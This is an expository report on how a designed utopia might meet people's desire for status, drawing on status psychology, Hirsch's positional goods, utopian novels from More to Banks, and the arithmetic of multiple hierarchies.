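# Proposals for satisfying the desire for status in a designed utopia

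## What does a person who wants status want?

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of a group. People seek it at work, among friends and in their neighbourhoods. A designed utopia is a society whose institutions, and perhaps whose inhabitants, someone chooses so that life goes well. Such a society would still have to deal with the desire for status after it had dealt with hunger, housing and disease. The desire is hard to satisfy because even a society rich enough to feed all its members cannot place each of them above the others. Proposals for meeting it range from dividing social life into many separate contests to creating beings who exist in order to admire, and which of these could work depends on what exactly people want when they want status.

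This report distinguishes several terms related to status. Rank is a person's place in an order from highest to lowest, and one person can move up only if another moves down. Esteem is a favourable judgement of a person based on their qualities or deeds. Recognition means treating someone as a person whose claims and judgements count, whatever their merits. A status hierarchy ranks people by one standard that a group shares, such as skill at chess. A person's reference group is the set of people they compare themselves with.

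*The Significance of Status* (Ridgeway and Markus, 2022) treats status as a distinct form of inequality based on differences in esteem, honour and respect. Status often accompanies wealth and power but does not reduce to them, so equalising incomes in a utopia would not by itself equalise status. Equal recognition is easier to arrange than esteem because a constitution can grant it to everyone, whereas esteem is a judgement about something in particular, which no law can make people hold.

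### Respect and fear

People gain standing through prestige, which is respect that others give freely, or through dominance, which is deference won by making others afraid. *The Economics of Social Status*, an essay on the blog Melting Asphalt, gives Meryl Streep as the pure case of prestige and Joseph Stalin as the pure case of dominance. Most hierarchies contain some of each, with rank "granted as well as grabbed", a phrase that Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) quote.

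Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in their research review *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, describe status as something people grant in exchange for benefits they expect. For example, a young player defers to an accomplished violinist because he hopes to learn from her, and his deference gives her a reason to teach him. He must believe that she has a skill that matters to him and some willingness to use it for his benefit, but neither belief has to be true. The review cites evidence that people who overrate their own competence seem more competent to others and gain status as a result, so sincere respect can rest on a mistake.

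Anderson and colleagues use "status" to mean only prestige and exclude studies of dominance. They note that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear, though they allow that some people may turn to intimidation after failing to win respect. The wider sense of the word, which covers a feared gang leader as well as an admired surgeon, suits utopian design better, because a designer has to address both the wish to be respected and the wish to dominate. A peaceful society can provide plenty of respect, but it can't satisfy the wish to dominate without making someone afraid.

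### Three readings of the desire

A violinist who wants status in music may want to be the best. If so, she wants a rank, which depends on how well others play as well as on how well she does. She could reach it by practising or by moving to a town where the other violinists are worse than she is. Proposals that shrink her reference group, or that open a new contest in which nobody yet holds first place, can give her that rank. More applause would not change her rank, since an audience can cheer for the second-best violinist without making her the best.

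She may instead want good judges to admire her playing, which is a wish for esteem. To satisfy it, she has to play well, the judges have to be able to tell, and their admiration has to come from what they hear. She does not have to be first, since a good judge can admire twenty violinists in a season. Moving to the small town now seems to leave her worse off, because she gains first place but loses the people whose opinion she wanted. An activity with real standards and a public that understands them would serve her better, and a demanding game might do this as well as concert performance.

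A person who wants status may want to feel admired. Anything that produces the feeling would then satisfy her, including a flatterer, an artificial admirer (a program or being created to admire her) or wireheading. Wireheading means producing the feeling that normally signals a desired state without producing the state.

Small changes to the story separate the readings. Suppose that the critics who praise her are actors paid by her father, and that she never finds out. She feels esteemed but isn't. Now suppose instead that the best judge of her time hears one of her recordings, thinks it superb, and dies before telling anyone. The judge esteemed her, but she never got to feel it. Neither event changes her rank in skill among violinists.

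Experiments can partly settle which reading fits most people. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, asked whether people want respect or want more respect than others get. They recruited students in groups of five, had them rate one another based on questionnaire scores, and then gave each student invented results. These showed the student's own status as either 4 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average status of the others as either 4 or 6. The 226 students in the analysis reported higher well-being when their own number was high, and also when the others' number was low. Students who saw 6 for both numbers felt no better than students who saw 4 for both.

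Anderson and Hildreth conclude from this that people don't care about their own level of respect at all, apart from how it compares with others'. The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The most informative contrast, between being high alone and being high along with everyone else, gave p = .051, just above the usual threshold of .05. Ratings from strangers who have seen someone's questionnaire scores are also a poor substitute for esteem earned over years.

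Their second study, an online survey of 715 people, suggests that rank and respect matter about equally, at least to people answering a hypothetical question. Each respondent chose between two imaginary groups. In the first, the respondent's status was 5 and the others averaged 6. In the second, the others averaged 4, and the respondent's status varied between versions of the question. When it was also 5, 75 per cent chose the second group. When it was 4.08, just above the others' average, 53 per cent did. When it was 3.33, which left the respondent below average in both groups, 27 per cent did. Anderson and Hildreth put the average weight on relative standing at .52, on a scale from 0 (caring only about one's own level) to 1 (caring only about the comparison).

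Neither study shows whether people want esteem or only the feeling of being esteemed. In the laboratory, the students saw ratings that nobody had actually given them, and their well-being still changed. Someone who cares only about the feeling would react this way, but so would someone who wants real esteem and believes she has just received it.

How much people want to outrank others also depends on what is being compared. Hill and Buss (2006), in *Envy and Positional Bias in the Evolutionary Psychology of Management*, offered 205 undergraduates similar choices. For income, 84 per cent of the men and 88 per cent of the women preferred a smaller sum that exceeded their peers' to a larger one that did not. For years of happy marriage, 83 per cent of the men and 77 per cent of the women preferred the larger number of years. If answers like these are typical, a designer needs to deal with competition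 in only some parts of life.

### Why plenty does not settle the matter

Economists call a good positional if, like first place, its value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. The term comes from Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which used it a little differently. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't grow, or can hardly grow, without a loss of quality. The scarcity can be physical, as with Old Master paintings, or social, as with status symbols, since a title doesn't distinguish anyone if everyone holds it. High status is a positional good on either definition.

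Hirsch argues that once rising productivity has supplied enough material goods to meet most people's basic needs, they start to want houses in the right suburb, superior jobs and marks of distinction. The supply of these cannot grow to match demand. A good may become crowded and deteriorate, as a quiet suburb does, or its price may rise until only the richest get it. For jobs, candidates have to meet more requirements. An orchestra has only one leader's chair, so if every candidate practises six hours a day where an earlier generation practised four, still only one of them gets it, though all have put in the extra hours. Shaharit's summary of the book, *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), takes its title from the usual image for this. Hirsch's chapter on such goods, *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, argues that no amount of growth can satiate the desire for distinction.

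The extra hours are not entirely wasted, because audiences hear better playing. Hirsch's son Donald makes a similar point about education in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, where he says that schooling helps some people get ahead of others but may also make everyone more productive. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected what he took to be Hirsch's central claim, that growth is only a rise in the price of positional goods. These are objections to a theory of growth, and even if both are correct, only one violinist can be in first place.

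The limit on rank is exact. If n people are ranked from 1 (highest) to n (lowest), their ranks add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the average rank is always (n + 1)/2. This also holds with ties, provided that tied people each get the average of the places they fill. Among twenty violinists, the average is 10.5. If the eighth-best improves and becomes third, she gains five places and five others lose one each. If all twenty become twice as good, their ranks stay the same. Tyssedal quotes the economist Robert Frank, who says the highest places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". The limit applies to each ranking separately, which is why some proposals create more rankings.

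A ranking doesn't determine how far apart people are. As Melting Asphalt points out, a person can be first by a wide margin or a narrow one, so a society could keep its ranking of violinists and still regard the twentieth nearly as well as the first. The total amount of esteem isn't fixed either, if esteem means a favourable judgement of someone's playing, because the judges can think better of all twenty. General improvement may therefore bring a violinist more esteem, though less than one might think if her judges raise their standards as the playing gets better.

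### Is the desire basic, or a means to other things?

Anderson and colleagues argue that the desire for respect is a fundamental motive. If they are right, a designer cannot dismiss it as shallow or as a by-product of scarcity that a rich society would outgrow. They count a motive as fundamental if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, and if it drives many kinds of behaviour, does not derive from another motive, and appears across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They conclude that the desire for respect meets all four criteria.

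The most extensive evidence concerns well-being. In groups of friends, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status reported higher well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of .45, which is substantial for such research. Business students became happier if their status rose after graduation and less happy if it fell. Tay and Diener (2011) surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected was associated with well-being in every region, although their measure also asked whether people felt proud of something. An analysis of 208 stress experiments found that the threat of a bad judgement from others raised cortisol, a stress hormone, more than any other threat compared. A study of killings in Detroit found that threats to status were the most common source of conflicts between men, some of which began over a pool table.

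Much of this evidence is correlational, and cheerful, healthy people may win respect more easily. Anderson and colleagues themselves call the cross-cultural research scant. Not everyone who wants respect wants to be on top. In one laboratory study, 88 per cent of participants preferred first or second place in a small group, but when researchers asked about people's actual workplaces, clubs and teams, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top. Later studies by the same team suggest that people settle for a lower place when they think the group expects it of them.

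Giving people more status may strengthen their desire for it, which is a problem for any plan to satisfy the desire that way. When experimenters assigned people high status, those people came to care more about receiving it. People will also pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it.

The rival view is that people want status for what it brings. One version holds that it brings acceptance, and that the desire for status is really a need to belong. A warm community without ranks would then be enough. Anderson and colleagues test this version and find evidence against it. In every study they reviewed that accounted for social acceptance, status still predicted well-being, self-esteem or health. People also protect their status in ways that don't make them more popular, such as refusing to ask for help.

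In the other version, people want status for the money, mates, favours and information it brings. Melting Asphalt calls status an intermediate good, something people acquire to exchange for other things, and remarks that nobody would play status games in Heaven, where souls lack for nothing. If that were right, abundance would end the desire for status after all. The review was not designed to test this version, but it cites one experiment that is evidence against it. People in five countries gave up money for applause, which would be odd if they wanted applause only as a way to get things like money. Hill and Buss suggest how both versions could be partly right. On their account, concern with relative position evolved because it once helped people win scarce resources, and a motive with that history could well outlast the scarcity. Designers of a utopia should probably expect the desire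 to weaken somewhat as status brings fewer benefits, but not to disappear.

Proposals for dealing with the remaining desire for status fall into five families. The first multiplies status hierarchies, so that someone who ranks low by one standard can rank high by another. The second creates small communities, where someone who would go unnoticed in a large world could have real standing among a few hundred neighbours. The third uses games and virtual worlds, where designers can supply as many challenges and honours as people want. The fourth creates artificial admirers, so that being admired doesn't depend on other people's limited attention. The fifth changes the desire itself, through upbringing, custom or alteration of the mind, until people can live well without standing above anyone.

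## What have utopian writers done with the wish to stand above others?

Writers were designing societies around the desire for status centuries before psychologists measured it. Most of their designs use one of four strategies. Thomas More tried to suppress the desire, Edward Bellamy directed it toward public service, and Charles Fourier gave it so many outlets that nearly everyone could win at something. Aldous Huxley imagined rulers who condition people from birth to want the place they get. Later novelists, including Ursula K. Le Guin, Cory Doctorow and Iain M. Banks, explored what might go wrong in societies like these.

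None of this is experimental evidence, because a novelist decides both the rules and how people respond to them. A scheme that works in a novel may fail in reality. But a detailed description of an institution can help readers notice a missing part or a motive that the designer overlooked.

### Farrell's dilemma

In *The Utopian Dilemma in the Western Political Imagination*, the literary scholar John Farrell (2023) thinks the wish for distinction is the main obstacle to utopia. He contrasts two views of happiness. The utopian view is that happiness comes from having good things, such as food, leisure and peace, so a well-run society could provide it for everyone. The other view, which he calls heroic after the world of Homer's *Iliad*, is that people want fame, respect and position most, and that life without the struggle for them would be dull and beneath human dignity. He calls the conflict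 a dilemma because he thinks people can't give up either the fair distribution of necessities or the freedom to pursue dignity.

Farrell accepts the familiar objection that utopia needs rulers of superhuman intellect and virtue, who have never existed, but he asks whether people would want to live in the society such rulers designed. He finds the heroic view hard to defend ethically, but he also finds its psychology difficult to dismiss. He points out that middle-class people in rich countries are materially better off than Napoleon was, but compare themselves with their peers instead. He also notes that when people are free to amuse themselves, they divide into teams and imitate war.

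The heroic wish Farrell describes combines several desires that a designer would need to separate. He treats distinction, dignity and respect as nearly the same thing when he discusses King Lear's grief at losing his retinue of knights. Lear may be grieving for his rank, but he may also be grieving for lost recognition, because his daughters no longer treat him as someone whose wishes count. A society can give everyone recognition, so a utopia conflicts with the wish for it only if its designers neglect it. The conflict is unavoidable only for people who want others to rank below them.

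### More and the golden chamber pots

In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More has a traveller named Raphael describe an island with no money or private property, where the head of each household takes what the family needs from public stores. Raphael says people elsewhere take more than they need out of fear of want and out of pride, which makes them think it glorious to outdo others in display. Full storehouses remove the fear but not the pride, so the islanders also have customs that leave little to display. They all wear the same style of undyed wool clothes, apart from differences that mark sex and marriage. The houses on a street look alike, and families exchange them by lot every ten years.

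Gold is a harder problem, because the state keeps a large store of it to pay foreign soldiers in wartime. If the rulers locked it in a tower, the people would suspect them of plotting to use it for themselves. If craftsmen made it into fine plate, the people might grow fond of the plate and refuse to melt it down. The Utopians therefore make chamber pots and slaves' chains out of gold and silver, and they force some slaves to wear gold earrings or coronets as a mark of disgrace. Children wear pearls and diamonds until they notice that only children do, and then put them aside without being told.

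More tests the arrangement by having three ambassadors visit from Anemolia, a distant country that knows little of Utopian customs. They arrive in cloth of gold with a hundred attendants, hoping to dazzle a people they believe to be poor. The crowd bows to the most plainly dressed servants and takes the ambassadors for slaves. One onlooker remarks that their gold chains are too thin to hold anybody. After a day in the city, the ambassadors are ashamed and take off their ornaments.

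In this scene, More rightly assumes that an ornament raises someone's standing only if onlookers associate it with people of high standing. A society can therefore ruin an ornament by putting it on people whom everyone looks down on, but it then needs such people. Utopia uses slaves, most of whom are criminals, either its own or condemned men whom its merchants acquire abroad. Gold is shameful there because slavery is, so More has changed the symbols of low standing without getting rid of low standing itself.

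More also keeps high standing in his Utopia. The Utopians put up statues of people who served the country well, partly to encourage others to imitate them. Streets compete over whose gardens are best. Old men get the best dishes first and share some of them. Priests recommend people to be excused from manual work to study, magistrates confirm the choice by secret vote, and scholars who disappoint go back to their trades. The Utopians choose their ambassadors, priests, senior magistrates and prince from these scholars. They do not tolerate open striving, and anyone who seeks an office is sure not to get it. More presents this rule as a cure for ambition, but it would be just as likely to select people who hide their ambition well. The island also relies on surveillance. There are no taverns, people need permission to travel, and everyone lives in full view of everyone else.

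Raphael counts the scheme a success because nobody is poor and because, he says, the Utopians have rooted out ambition and faction. The garden competitions and the statues make the second claim hard to believe, and More does not vouch for it. More's narrator, who shares his name, privately thinks several of the customs are absurd. He objects most to common ownership, since it would abolish the nobility and splendour that most people consider the true ornaments of a state. He ends by saying that Utopia has much he would like to see in Europe but doesn't expect to. The ambassadors' visit makes it believable that a custom could change what people admire, but it can't show whether Utopians who lost interest in gold would compete less or only compete over gardens.

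### Bellamy's industrial army

Bellamy's scheme relies on the ambition that More's disguises. In *Looking Backward From 2000 to 1887* (1888), a Bostonian named Julian West falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when every citizen receives the same income. His host, Dr Leete, explains that people still work hard because they compete for rank in an industrial army.

Recruits spend three years as common labourers and then learn a trade. Their record as apprentices decides whether they start in the first, second or third grade of that trade, and many trades divide each grade into two classes. Workers are regraded at regular intervals. The newspapers print the results, and everyone promoted receives the nation's thanks and a new badge, iron for the third grade, silver for the second and gilt for the first. The badge is so small that a stranger might not see it. Workers in the higher grades have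 first choice of the kind of work, and officers come from the top class. Workers who miss promotion can still win an honourable mention, or a prize for a single feat.

Bellamy designed the bottom of the order carefully. The grades and classes are equal in size, and Leete says the lowest class never holds more than one-ninth of the army. (With three grades of two equal classes, the lowest class would hold a sixth of the graded workers, so the figure implies finer divisions or a share of the whole army.) Most people in the lowest class have just finished their apprenticeships and expect to rise. The design is clever because, although the average place can never improve, most people can spend their working lives moving up if newcomers enter at the bottom and veterans leave at forty-five.

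Workers will still notice who in their own year moved up faster. Regrading also pushes some people down, and the demotions may hurt more than the promotions please. Leete supposes that the few who never leave the lowest class are as insensitive to their position as they are unable to improve it. He offers no evidence for this belief, which would be convenient for anyone designing a ranking.

In Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, the nation's highest honour is a red ribbon, which the people award by vote to great authors, artists, engineers, physicians and inventors. Only a limited number may wear it at one time. Leete says that every bright young man loses sleep over it, as he did, and jokes that his wife would never have married him if he hadn't promised to win it. That night West reads the masterpiece of a novelist the Leetes admire and is struck that its plot makes no use of social pride or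 ambition. These details, which appear in the same chapter, seem inconsistent, because people who lose sleep over a ribbon would surely write novels about it.

Leete doesn't think much of the motive he relies on. He says that nobler people measure duty by their own abilities and find rivalry absurd, and that the ranks exist for "inferior natures" who need a spur. He also insists that everyone who does their best is equally deserving, however little they produce. People too ill or disabled for ordinary grading join a separate corps with lighter work and its own insignia, and they receive the same income as everyone else because they are human beings. Someone who is able to work but persistently refuses is put in solitary confinement on bread and water. Bellamy's citizens are therefore entitled to equal recognition, but they are also publicly ranked by how well they work at every regrading.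 West objects that the incentives are too strong and the pace too hot for young men. Leete replies that nobody's livelihood depends on rank, the hours are short and the competition ends in middle age.

Bellamy counts the scheme a success if people work diligently under capable officers and nobody is in want. According to the history website Bunk, he began the book as a fantasy but decided while writing it that he had found a definite plan for reorganising industry, modelled on the army. CommonWealth Beacon's *Looking Backward at 2000* reports that the book had sold about 400,000 copies in America by 1897 and that readers founded Bellamy clubs. These figures show that many people liked reading about the industrial army, but not whether they would have liked wearing an iron badge in it at the age of forty.

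### Huxley's castes and the Cyprus experiment

Huxley (1932), in *Brave New World*, imagines rulers who grow people in bottles, sort them into castes from Alphas down to Epsilons, and condition each caste to like the life it will lead. The lower castes are content, though they make up eight-ninths of the population, while Bellamy's lowest class is at most one-ninth of the army. An Epsilon doesn't resent running a lift, and nobody has to give him esteem, because his conditioning has left him unable to want a higher place.

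In chapter 16 of Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, defends the caste system to the Savage, who grew up outside it. The Savage asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha, the highest caste. Mond answers by describing an experiment. The Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants, settled 22,000 Alphas there with all the farm and factory equipment they needed, and left them to govern themselves. The Alphas worked the land badly, went on strike and ignored the laws. Those assigned low-grade work for a time schemed to get high-grade jobs, and those with high-grade jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war. After 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

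The Cyprus experiment in *Brave New World* shows what happens when a state raises people to expect privileged work and then gives them too little of it. The state had conditioned the settlers for Alpha work, and Mond himself says that a man with that conditioning would go mad if he had to do an Epsilon's job. Because the settlers were not ordinary people of equal ability, the experiment would not prove that a society of equals must tear itself apart even if it had really happened, though readers sometimes remember it that way.

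The shortage was also partly the Controllers' doing. Mond says their Inventions Office holds thousands of plans for labour-saving processes, which they refuse to use because they believe extra leisure makes workers restless. With those processes, the settlers on Cyprus would have had much less drudgery to fight over. They might still have fought over who ran the island, since no machine can increase the number of first places, but Huxley's experiment doesn't separate the two causes of conflict.

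Conditioning also works less well near the top. Alphas have enough freedom of mind to be dissatisfied, and the state sends those who become too individual to live on islands with others like them. Bernard Marx, an Alpha, falls to his knees and begs not to go. Mond thinks Bernard is a fool, because the most interesting people in the world live on the islands, "every one, in a word, who's any one". The state needs the islands because it can't make everyone accept the place it gives them.

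Mond measures success by stability and contentment. He admits that *Othello* is better than the entertainments his citizens get, but says that people have to choose between happiness and high art. Huxley doesn't share Mond's standard, and he opens the book with a passage by the philosopher Nicolas Berdyaev, who fears that utopias have become achievable and asks how to avoid them. Readers who find the World State repellent learn that they don't regard contentment as enough, but not whether conditioning of this kind is possible, because Huxley just assumes that it is.

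### Fourier's rival pear-growers

Charles Fourier (1772–1837), a French social theorist, thought that a good society should give people more intrigue and competition because they love both. He considered ambition one of the basic human passions, and the University of Strasbourg's *Cardinal passions*, a summary of his system, records his complaint that existing society neglects the demands of ambition "under the pretext of friendship". Fourier calls the love of plotting the true destination of man and contrasts it with the "insipid calm" that moralists recommend. He observes that people who are stiff and dull at a formal party become quick and lively as soon as they are conspiring together.

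His communities, called phalanxes, would each have about 1,620 members, who would do all their work in what he called series, sets of small groups that do the same kind of work but differ in taste. His best-known example is a series of pear-growers, which Libertarian Labyrinth's *The Lesson of the Pear Growers' Series* traces to a note in *The Theory of the Four Movements* (1808). All the members love pears, but each group prefers particular varieties. The University of Strasbourg's *The mechanism of series* explains that the differences between neighbouring groups should be small because groups compete more fiercely the closer they are in taste, while groups far apart can be friends.

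The groups are arranged in order, with a centre and two wings. Fourier, in *Charles Fourier on the Pear-Growers' Series*, expects the wings to join forces against the centre, while the groups at the far tips side with the centre against the wings. Within a wing, the men's groups compete with the women's and with one another. Districts also compete, and the one whose series has the best gradation and the sharpest contrasts produces the best fruit. A grower therefore has many rivals, most of whom are allies in some other contest.

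Other features of the design stop any one defeat from mattering too much. According to the University of Strasbourg, each person practises about forty crafts, with a separate group for each. Someone who grows poor pears may be admired in the group that makes preserves, and the rival who beat her in the orchard may be on her side there. The groups also split each job into parts, and Fourier has every member do only the part he or she claims to excel at. There are many titles as well as many jobs, up to an "omniarch" who presides loosely over the phalanxes of the whole earth. Fourier even keeps armies, though they do productive work and wage campaigns over cookery.

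Fourier's utopia is the hardest case for Farrell's thesis among the older utopias. Farrell lists a refusal of competition among the typical features of utopian writing, though he allows that utopias do not always reverse every feature of the heroic world. Fourier plans his society in minute detail and fills it with rivalry, factions and glory, so a designed society need not be hostile to distinction. A defender of the heroic view could reply that Fourier has made distinction trivial, since a victory over the next row of fruit trees is not what Achilles wanted. The reply has some force, but it changes the complaint to one about how much is at stake in the contests.

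Fourier wrote his scheme as a proposal, not as a story, and he judges success by the harvest and by the pleasure people take in their work. But he mostly asserts that the scheme would succeed. He says the mechanism will produce magnificent fruit, but gives no reason to think that having forty sets of rivals would make people eager rather than exhausted, or that a feud in the orchard wouldn't spread beyond it. He also assumes that people care about the judgement of every group they join. If the phalanx came to regard music as important and pear-growing as trivial, few people would respect the best pear-grower for coming first.

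### Looking for the faults

Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) is set partly on Anarres, a poor, dry moon that anarchists have settled. They have no government, money or private property, and adults scold children for "egoizing" when they show off. Anarres thus resembles More's island without the magistrates and the slaves. But the physicist Shevek finds that some people there still have power over others. An older colleague, Sabul, controls which work in physics gets into print and who may correspond with scientists on the neighbouring planet. Sabul envies Shevek, who understands his own work better than Sabul does, and demands co-authorship in return for getting it published. Sabul has this power, which no law gives him, because paper and posts are scarce and other people defer to his judgement.

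Shevek's friend Bedap argues that public opinion has become a government on Anarres that nobody can vote out. Another friend, Tirin, writes a satirical play, receives a public reprimand and ends up in an asylum. More's Utopians also rely on neighbours watching one another. Le Guin's point is hard to dismiss, even though she invented the evidence. People who decide what others can publish or do have standing, and a society that refuses to call it standing will find it harder to control. But Le Guin doesn't reject Anarres. For her, a society succeeds if its members stay free to change it, and at the end Shevek goes home to continue a revolution that he thinks has stalled.

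Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003) takes the opposite approach and makes standing completely visible. In his future, technology has abolished death and material want, and a currency called Whuffie has replaced money. A person's Whuffie rises and falls with other people's opinion of them, and anyone can look up anyone else's score. Whuffie buys the things that are still scarce, such as a good table or a say in how to run a ride at Disney World, where the story takes place. The system is attractive because, in principle, nobody can get rich except by doing things that other people appreciate.

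The hero, Jules, belongs to a group that looks after one of the old rides, and a rival group with newer technology is winning the public over. He fights back by sabotage, loses almost all his Whuffie and discovers how people treat someone whose score is close to zero. Jules, who was murdered and then restored from a backup copy, also learns that his best friend arranged the killing in return for the rivals' help in rebuilding his own lost Whuffie. Bellamy kept income separate from rank so that a worker who failed would lose only pride. Doctorow links the two again, at least for luxuries, which probably leads people to pursue the score by any means that raises it. A high score then shows that others approve of someone, but not that the person has earned it.

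Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) is the better test of Farrell, because nothing has gone wrong in its utopia. The Culture is a vast society without poverty, money or much law, governed by machines called Minds that outclass humans at nearly everything. Jernau Gurgeh is one of its finest game-players. He earned his rank by skill and is admired by people who can judge that skill, but he is bored, and nothing in his life depends on whether he wins. When a malicious drone offers to help him cheat in a match to achieve a perfect result that nobody in the Culture has ever managed, he gives in. The drone then blackmails him into travelling to the Empire of Azad, where an immensely complicated game decides who gets which post, and the winner becomes emperor.

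Gurgeh plays better there than he ever has. He also sees that the stakes depend on the Empire's brutality, with people tortured and enslaved for the amusement of those above them. He defeats the emperor, and the Empire collapses, as the Culture's agents intended when they sent him. Banks clearly prefers the Culture. He judges it a success because its people are free and safe, and he doesn't count one restless champion as a failure. But he concedes much of Farrell's argument. In the Culture, Gurgeh has distinction without danger, and he feels fully alive only where losing can ruin a person. The Culture can offer him as many contests as Fourier could wish for, but it can't give them those stakes while keeping its people safe.

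How much this shows about real people depends on how common people like Gurgeh are. Most of the Culture's citizens in the book, including his friends, play games, throw parties and seem happy. Banks wrote about the exception because a contented player would have given him no plot. Farrell's wider argument has the same problem. He notes that happy societies make dull reading, and he treats the appeal of stories about strife as a disquieting sign of what people want from life. But people enjoy reading about shipwrecks without wanting to be in one. The literature he studies is good evidence that readers like conflict in books, but much weaker evidence that they would be miserable in a society without it.

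## Can separate status hierarchies let most people rank high?

Fourier gave each member of his phalanx about forty crafts, so that someone who lost a contest in the orchard could still win one in the kitchen. More recent defenders of the idea drop the detailed plan and argue that people who are free to form groups will create enough separate status hierarchies for most people to do well in at least one. Whether this can work is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the answer depends on which hierarchies people judge themselves by and whose opinions matter to them.

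### Everyone at the top of a ladder

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), applied the idea to self-esteem, which people base largely on how they compare with others on dimensions such as intelligence, strength or skill at music. If everyone gives these dimensions the same weights, they all arrive at much the same ranking, and the people at the bottom know their position. Nozick thought a society would do better with no common weighting. A good cook who cares most about food and a good chess player who cares most about chess can then both conclude, without getting any facts wrong, that they do well at what matters.

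In *The Economics of Status*, the economist David Friedman (2006) describes reaching a similar view as an undergraduate at Harvard. He calls Harvard in one respect the perfect social system, with "everyone at the top of his own ladder". Students who cared about drama knew that the rest of the university was there to be their audience, and students who cared about politics knew that their friends were there to attend meetings and vote for them. Friedman admits that he exaggerates, but he has since seen the same thing in hobbies. A male nurse may have a job of modest standing and also be King of the Middle Kingdom in the Society for Creative Anachronism, a medieval re-enactment club. His being king does not lower the standing of doctors, who still know that they are at the top of the medical ladder.

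Friedman concludes that a society should above all avoid a ranking of people on which everyone agrees. If such a ranking emerges anyway, he expects people to subvert it by forming subgroups with their own rankings. A commenter on his essay attributes to Nozick a further warning against abolishing any dimension on which people differ. Making everyone equal in one respect may leave more people feeling inferior, because it removes a way for someone to rank near the top. In More's Utopia, for example, everyone wears the same undyed wool, so a person whose only talent was dressing well would have no way to excel.

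Another commenter objected that the Harvard actors may have thought they were important, but this was a delusion. Friedman replied that status, as he uses the word, depends on what other people think, but each person has some choice about which other people matter. While the actors are on stage, the audience really is watching them. His reply holds within the theatre, because an actor admired by people who have seen her act has real esteem. She is mistaken only if she infers that the whole university shares their interest in drama.

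Kaufman (2018), in *Parallel Status Hierarchies*, argues that status requires agreement only among the people nearby. Everyone in a village of a hundred can believe that even its lowest-status member ranks above outsiders, though they can't each believe they are the highest-status person in the village. Every other village can believe the same about itself, and so can groups such as birdwatchers and folk dancers. Kaufman compares this to most drivers thinking they are above average, which could be true by their own standards if some aim for speed, others for safety and others for being considerate. He would like more subcultures because feeling high in status seems to make people happier and healthier, although he notes that the health studies are only correlational. The writer Julia Galef endorsed his argument and compared the new sources of status to "printing free $ w/out inflation".

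### Splitting one ranking into ten

The blogger Katja Grace is more doubtful. She says that in the simplest models, the total amount of status stays the same however many subcultures people divide into, though she grants that extra subcultures may seem to give everyone more.

To illustrate her point, suppose that 100 people belong to one hierarchy, and that each person's percentile is the percentage of other members they outrank. The first person has a percentile of 100, the last has 0, and the average is 50. Now suppose that the 100 people split into ten groups of ten and care only about their rank within their own group. There are now ten first places instead of one, but there are also ten last places, so the average percentile is still 50. Ten people are in the top tenth of their hierarchy both before and after the split.

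Splitting a hierarchy does change who ranks high. If a designer puts the ten best people in one group, the next ten in another and so on, the eleventh-best person, who used to outrank 90 per cent of the others, now outranks everybody else in the group, while the tenth-best, who may be hardly any better, goes from outranking 91 per cent to outranking nobody.

The new first places may also be worth less than the old one. Besley and Ghatak, in *Status Incentives*, study rewards such as "employee of the month", which cost an organisation nothing to hand out. They point out that such a reward conveys status only if it is scarce and a clear rule reserves it for the deserving. Ten champions among 100 people are less scarce than one. Galef's comparison would then fail, because creating more titles would reduce the value of each, just as printing money causes inflation. The comparison holds if members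 of each group care only about the scarcity of their own group's title.

### Judging oneself by one's best result

Splitting a status hierarchy doesn't help people because each person still has only one rank. People could gain if they had several ranks and judged themselves by their best one.

Suppose k hierarchies each rank the whole population, and a person's rank in one is independent of their rank in the others. If percentiles are written as numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that someone's percentile in a given hierarchy falls below x is x, so the chance that all k fall below x is x^k. The person's best percentile therefore has the density kx^(k − 1), and its average is the integral of x · kx^(k − 1) from 0 to 1, which equals k/(k + 1). This average is 0.5 with one hierarchy, 0.9 with nine, and about 0.98 with Fourier's forty crafts.

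The same reasoning gives the chance of being outstanding at something. A person has a 99 per cent chance of missing the top 1 per cent of any one hierarchy, and so a chance of 0.99^k of missing it in all k hierarchies. With 100 hierarchies, about 63 per cent of people (1 − 0.99^100) are in the top 1 per cent of at least one. There are as many of these top places as people, but chance distributes them unevenly. About 37 per cent of people get none, another 37 per cent get one, and the remaining 26 per cent get two or more.

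These results look much better than those of splitting, but they depend entirely on what people pay attention to. The population's average percentile across all k hierarchies is still 0.5, and a person's lowest percentile averages 1/(k + 1). With nine hierarchies, a typical person is near the 90th percentile in one and near the 10th in another. Someone who dwells on failures would be worse off with more hierarchies. Friedman thinks people can choose to pay more attention to the circles where they have status, which he counts as one of the ways humans double-cross their genes.

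People who give equal weight to all their hierarchies gain protection from extremes. In a single hierarchy, percentiles have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 29 points. The average of ten unrelated percentiles has a standard deviation of only about 9, so few people do very badly or very well overall. The Late Enlightenment's *How to Game Status Hierarchies* (2012), a blog post responding to Grace, similarly argues that someone who falls out with their poker friends can spend more time with their birdwatching friends, so no one group can take away all of their standing.

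All these figures are for unrelated abilities, but real abilities are often related. Good health, free time, money and self-confidence probably help people do better at chess, cookery and politics. The table below compares the unrelated case with one where any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 means the abilities are unrelated, and 1 means that people rank in the same order in both. The table assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and that a single shared factor, such as general talent, accounts for the correlation.

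| Number of hierarchies | Average best percentile, unrelated abilities | Average best percentile, correlation 0.5 | In the top 1% of at least one, unrelated abilities | In the top 1% of at least one, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
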